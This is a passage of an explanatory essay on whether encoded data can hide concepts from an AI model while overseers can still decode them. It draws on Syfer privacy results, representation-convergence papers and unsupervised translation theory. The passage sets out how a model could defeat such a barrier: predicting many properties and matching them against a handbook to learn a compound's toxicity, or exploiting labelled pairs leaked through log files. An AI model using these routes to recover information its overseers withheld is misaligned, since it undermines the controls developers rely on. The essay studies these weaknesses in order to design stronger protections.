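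They measured privacy by guesswork, the number of guesses an attacker needs to find one correct pair of an image and its code. This is a strict measure, because a scheme fails if it exposes even a single patient. The attacker has all the originals, as in the matching challenge that NeuraCrypt failed, but cannot have other images encoded. With 10,000 images and 10,000 codes, random guessing takes about 10,000 attempts:

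| Method | Guesses needed | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|
| InstaHide | 1 | not compared here |
| DP-Image (adds random noise) | 1,379 | 53 |
| Syfer | 8,411 | 78 |
| Original images, same type of model | | 84 |
| Original images, best model | | 86 |

Syfer reduced an attacker to nearly random guessing, while models trained on its encoded data scored six points lower than the same type of model trained on the originals. Adding enough noise instead to get even a fraction of that protection left the diagnoses barely better than chance.

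However, the trained attackers that Yala and colleagues used needed 8,411 guesses, and a stronger attacker might need far fewer. Guesswork is defined for an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could search for a key that turns the 10,000 originals into the 10,000 codes. Since 60 pairs were enough to determine NeuraCrypt's weights, 10,000 images probably determine Syfer's key as well, and this attacker would then need one guess. Syfer's protection against matching therefore depends on the attacker's limited computing power, as encryption's does, but it isn't based on a hardness assumption that cryptographers have studied.

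Syfer also hides what the labels mean. The hospital randomly renames the diagnoses before publishing, so someone can train a model to separate class 1 from class 2 without finding out which is the disease. Yala and colleagues note that this works only if the classes are equally common. For the same reason, a reused coin toss hid the metals only when they made up exactly half the samples.

### What an overseer could read from such a code

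A code can meet all three demands and still be useless. Suppose the chemistry AI only has to predict melting points. The keeper could give it a code made of the melting point followed by an ordinary encryption of everything else about the compound. The model would be right every time, the overseer could decrypt the rest and see whether the compound was poisonous, and the mapper would learn only the melting point. But the keeper has to know the melting point beforehand, which is the same difficulty as in the theorem about the ideal encoder. The model also does nothing with the encrypted part, so decrypting it would give the overseer only facts the keeper already had, not anything the model had worked out.

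Without the encrypted part, the overseer would get only the melting point. To see how the model represents toxicity, the overseer needs a model that can tell poisonous compounds from harmless ones. If the model learned to do this without the key, the codes must contain a pattern that a mapper without the key could also learn from enough labelled codes.

A useful chemistry model would also have to predict more than one property, which makes the theorem about many concepts a practical threat. Suppose the model learns to predict density, conductivity, solubility and many other properties from the codes. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have about a million combinations, enough to pick out a single compound from a large collection. With a chemical handbook, the model could find the compound that has the predicted properties and read whether it is poisonous. It could do this without finding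 the key or comparing any distances, because the labels it trained on connect the codes to the handbook.

Real properties overlap and predictions contain errors, so the model would need more than twenty properties, but an accurate melting point narrows the search much more than a yes-or-no answer does. The keeper could rename the properties, as Syfer renames diagnoses, so that the model predicts "property 7" instead of "density". A mapper would then have to work out which property is which from how often each occurs and which ones occur together. This is unsupervised alignment again, but with a few dozen properties to match instead of a million compounds.

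The attack still depends on a handbook that lists toxicity alongside the other properties. The developers can withhold that information from the model more easily than they can hide the properties it was trained to predict.

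## Whether the mapper has a matching structure to compare with

A reference set, such as a handbook of compounds, helps a model only if it describes things by properties like the ones the model has learned. A code can have a lot of structure and still match none of the mapper's reference sets, or match the wrong one.

Suppose a code places iron at 0 on a line, copper at 1, salt at 4 and sugar at 6. The mapper's reference set comes from cookbooks, where the metals appear only as pans, and it places salt at 0, sugar at 1, copper at 4 and iron at 6. Both lines have the same six pairwise distances, so the mapper finds a perfect fit. It labels iron as salt, copper as sugar, salt as copper and sugar as iron, and it cannot detect these errors from the distances.

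With thousands of concepts, such an exact coincidence is very unlikely. Two sets that are organized differently will usually fit badly, so the mapper will learn little. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that the reference set has relations similar to those in the code.

### Do capable models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this premise. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world.

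They give a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Many networks learn by judging whether two observations belong together. For a common family of these, training pushes the inner product of two embeddings towards

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant,

where P(a) is how often a occurs and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If salt appears in 1% of all scenes but in 8% of scenes with sugar, the ratio is 8. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one photograph and one caption, and that no two events share either. The ratios are then the same for photographs and captions, so both networks learn the same table of inner products, apart from a constant. That is nearly the table XᵀX, which determines a set of embeddings up to a rotation or reflection. In this ideal world, training on photographs instead of captions would amount to little more than choosing a random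 key of the kind that Dar's method removes.

Real captions leave things out, so Huh and colleagues also looked for convergence in practice. They listed each item's nearest neighbours according to two networks and measured how much the lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with each other. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours and about a thousand items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. Still, on average, more than eight of an item's ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the networks.

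### Agreement on neighbours and agreement on distances

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why raw scores exaggerate the agreement. First, some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the two networks' whole tables of inner products. When embeddings have many dimensions and there are few items, even unrelated tables look somewhat alike, so wider networks score higher by chance. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 scores can be high by chance alone.

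Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing between images and captions many times and recompute the score, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the raw score. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, on 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. For the overlap of neighbour lists, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. (A weaker trend does not mean that no global similarity is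 left, only that there is little evidence of it growing with ability.)

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs, and its rank correlation with neighbour-list overlap was 0.968. Agreement on relations therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

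They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. The weight is exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/t), where D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths, each measured relative to typical distances in its own network, and t sets the tolerance:

| Tolerance t | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
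| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row looks worse than it is because, at that tolerance, even a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight by almost two-thirds. As a rough estimate, all three rows are what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 15 to 20% on average. A mapper could still work with errors of that size. The bigger obstacle is that most links are not shared.

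Some of the similarity may also have little to do with reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on CKA, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes part of the similarity to shared architecture. A mapper can use similarity whatever its cause, but similarity due to architecture might disappear if the keeper built an unusual network.

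All these scores start from the correct pairing, which an unsupervised mapper lacks. To find it, the mapper needs features it can compute on each side separately, and distances are the richest source of them. An item's sorted distances to all the others may be enough to identify it. A list of ten neighbours isn't enough by itself, because every item has one. The mapper therefore has to look for distinctive patterns among neighbours of neighbours, and most of these will be misleading if only one or two links in ten are the same on both sides. Local agreement is more useful for extending a match the mapper already has.

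The kind of agreement between vision and language that holds up best is therefore the least helpful for making a first match. This does not apply to the text encoders that Dar aligned, whose codes differed by little more than a rotation. The 2026 findings weaken the fourth premise for networks that learned from different kinds of data, but leave it strong for networks that learned from similar text.

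### When two languages don't line up

Researchers in machine translation ran into the same problem earlier. Around 2017 they learned to build bilingual dictionaries without translations, by rotating the word embeddings of one language onto those of another. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested the limits of this approach in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). A leading method worked well for English and Spanish but found almost no correct translations between English and Estonian, Finnish or Greek. It also tended to fail when the two collections of text covered different subjects, such as parliamentary debates and medicine, even if the languages were similar. vec2vec's weaker results on medical records fit this pattern.

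Some of these failures came from the search, not the embeddings. Later in 2018, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre made a rough first match by comparing each word's sorted list of similarities to other words, then improved it over many rounds. Their method found about a third of the English–Finnish translations in a standard test. But in 2019, Vulić and colleagues tried 210 language pairs and found that, even with better searches, fully unsupervised methods still failed completely on 87. Where these methods did work, they never did better than the same procedure started from 500 to 1,000 known translations.

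### Matching images to words without captions

A mapper can sometimes match photographs to words, even though they differ more than two languages do. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten everyday categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. They averaged the image embeddings in each category, averaged the text embeddings of several phrases naming it, and looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances between categories. Ten categories allow only 3.6 million pairings, few enough to check them all. With the best vision model, they matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of images and 100% on another, compared with 10% expected by chance.

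The search had to be thorough. In one test, the best pairing matched every category correctly, but two standard approximate methods, which stop at a pairing that small changes cannot improve, got only 34% and 38% of the categories right. The new solver found the best pairing for up to 40 categories. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so matching 100 categories takes about 100,000 times as long as matching 10.

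Two features of these experiments make them easier than a real mapper's task. For the larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected the categories whose distances agreed best between images and text, which required knowing the true pairing. Matching was mostly accurate with fewer than 40 of these categories and got worse with more. The averages also relied on knowing which images belonged together. When an algorithm had to sort the images into ten groups itself before matching the groups to words, the best combination of models labelled 51.1% of images correctly, and the others between 27% and 45%. The best result is well above chance and close to the 47.4% in the later experiment on naming categories, but still far less accurate than a dictionary would need to be.

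### How much common ground a translator needs

Two theories address when translation is possible at all. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether people could ever translate the calls of sperm whales, for which no parallel texts exist. They assume that the correct translator belongs to a known family of possible translators and never turns two different messages into the same text. They also assume access to a prior, a program that scores how plausible a text is in the target language. The learner picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall.

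Their small example uses three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones about which sea animals eat which. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* probably means "shark". *Eog* appears in a sentence with *siarc*, as "salmon" does with "sharks", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

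To generalize this, they treat each language as a network of facts, with a link from one animal to another that it eats. Each animal has d links on average, and α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the source has r animals, the target has n, and the learner sees m sentences, then with high probability the share of mistranslated sentences is at most about

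log n / (α²d) + (1/α)·√(r log n / m),

up to constant factors. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, which depends only on how much the two sides have in common and how many relations each concept has. The more complex the language, the less common ground the learner needs. But halving the agreement means that each concept needs four times as many relations. An agreement of 0.15, roughly what the neighbour lists of vision and language models suggest, would call for about 44 times as many as perfect agreement. (Real embeddings are not random networks, so this is only an illustration.)

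A second model drops the network and assumes only that both languages avoid some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will eventually produce such a sentence. If α is now the share of texts that are nonsense, the error is at most about ln|Θ|/(α·min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| the number of different texts in the source language. This guarantee is very weak for a large key. If the translator were a rotation with 4.7 million bits, and a tenth of texts were nonsense, the full bound would require about two billion texts to guarantee an error below 10%. Dar needed about 26,000 on each side, but his method had hundreds of coordinates per text, whereas a verdict of "plausible" or "nonsense" provides less than one bit.

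Like the results on key equivocation, these bounds cover what the data determine but not how much computation the search takes. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. The cook who mistakes iron for salt is in much the same position.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

The other theory starts from the concepts themselves. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. The answer is that hers must meet two conditions:

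- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it explains everything that connects them. Bob's latent must meet this condition too.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, which can be measured in either one. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region provides no more information about the other. If Bob can explain everything the two regions have in common, his explanation must therefore contain the temperature, even if he has no word for it.

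The proof starts from the condition that Bob's latent must carry all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, it must be possible to work it out from each part alone.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

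This supports the idea that different minds share some concepts, but it does not settle whether a key can hide them. If a fixed key scrambles Bob's latent without losing information, Alice's latent is still a function of the scrambled version. That function is a decoder with the key built in. The theorem proves that the decoder exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

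### A model that has only seen chemistry

The chemistry AI and its overseers would share many concepts of this kind. Temperature, density and the elements are stable features of the world, and any model that predicts experiments well has to keep track of them. A mapper who has matched sodium, chlorine and a few hundred other substances can use their positions to identify more, and then look up what people know about each.

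An outsider who knows the general kind of training data doesn't have to rely on convergence. They can train a second chemistry model on public data and use its embeddings, each labelled with the compound's name, as the reference set. This would recreate the favourable conditions of the vec2vec experiments. Keeping human data out of the chemistry AI therefore offers little protection against an outsider who wants to identify compounds.

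The lack of a matching structure offers more protection when the model is the mapper and the concepts are about people. Huh and colleagues accept that networks cannot converge on information that one of them never received, such as a belief in freedom of speech, which no photograph conveys. They also think that systems built for a single purpose might find shortcuts and not converge at all. A chemistry model would have nothing in its representations that corresponds to embarrassment or consent, so a mapper would have nothing to match those concepts with.

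Toxicity falls between these cases. A compound's structure largely determines whether it is poisonous, so a code that identifies the structure contains the answer in principle. But toxicity to people also depends on human biology, and if the model's task never required that information, its code may have no direction that separates poisonous compounds from harmless ones. A mapper would then have to identify the compound and look up its toxicity in a handbook.

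The gap might also close after training. If the model were given a news story about lead in drinking water and recognized the word for lead, it could begin to learn what the surrounding words mean. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which whales discuss their sonar and the best available English translation is "(something about echolocation)". Even that vague translation narrows down the subject, and further text would narrow it more.

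The convergence experiments described here tested language models trained on human writing and vision models trained on pictures that people had chosen to take. They don't show how closely a network trained only on molecules would resemble either kind of model.

### Labelled pairs as a key

The overseer does not need this convergence, because it can encode a few hundred compounds that it knows to be poisonous or harmless and fit a decoder that separates the two groups of codes. This works however the code is organized, as long as the two groups are separable. In the cookery example, an overseer who had encoded iron, copper, salt and sugar would know which code was which.

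So the overseer has an advantage over the mapper even without a secret rotation or any encryption, because the overseer has labelled pairs and the mapper has to rely on resemblance. In the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner trained on correct translations has an error of about ln|Θ|/m, regardless of α, the share of texts that are nonsense in both languages. Without the translations, the error in their model of shared nonsense is larger by a factor of 1/α, provided the language is rich enough. In that model, labelled pairs remove half the error if half of all texts are nonsense in both languages, and nearly all of it if hardly any are.

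Labelled pairs are easy to leak and hard to replace, and anyone who obtains the overseer's examples can fit the same decoder. If poisonous and harmless compounds form two tight clusters, one labelled compound from each may be enough. When the reference set partly resembles the code, a few pairs are much more useful, because each one also helps to match its neighbours. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed only 15 known pairs to match most of the texts that two collections had in common.

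Such pairs can leak through a log file that records a compound's name next to its code, or through a document that reaches the model with the encoded sample it describes. An overseer who relies on the mapper having nothing to compare with must therefore guard the labelled examples as carefully as any other key, and keep the model from seeing a code and its human name together.
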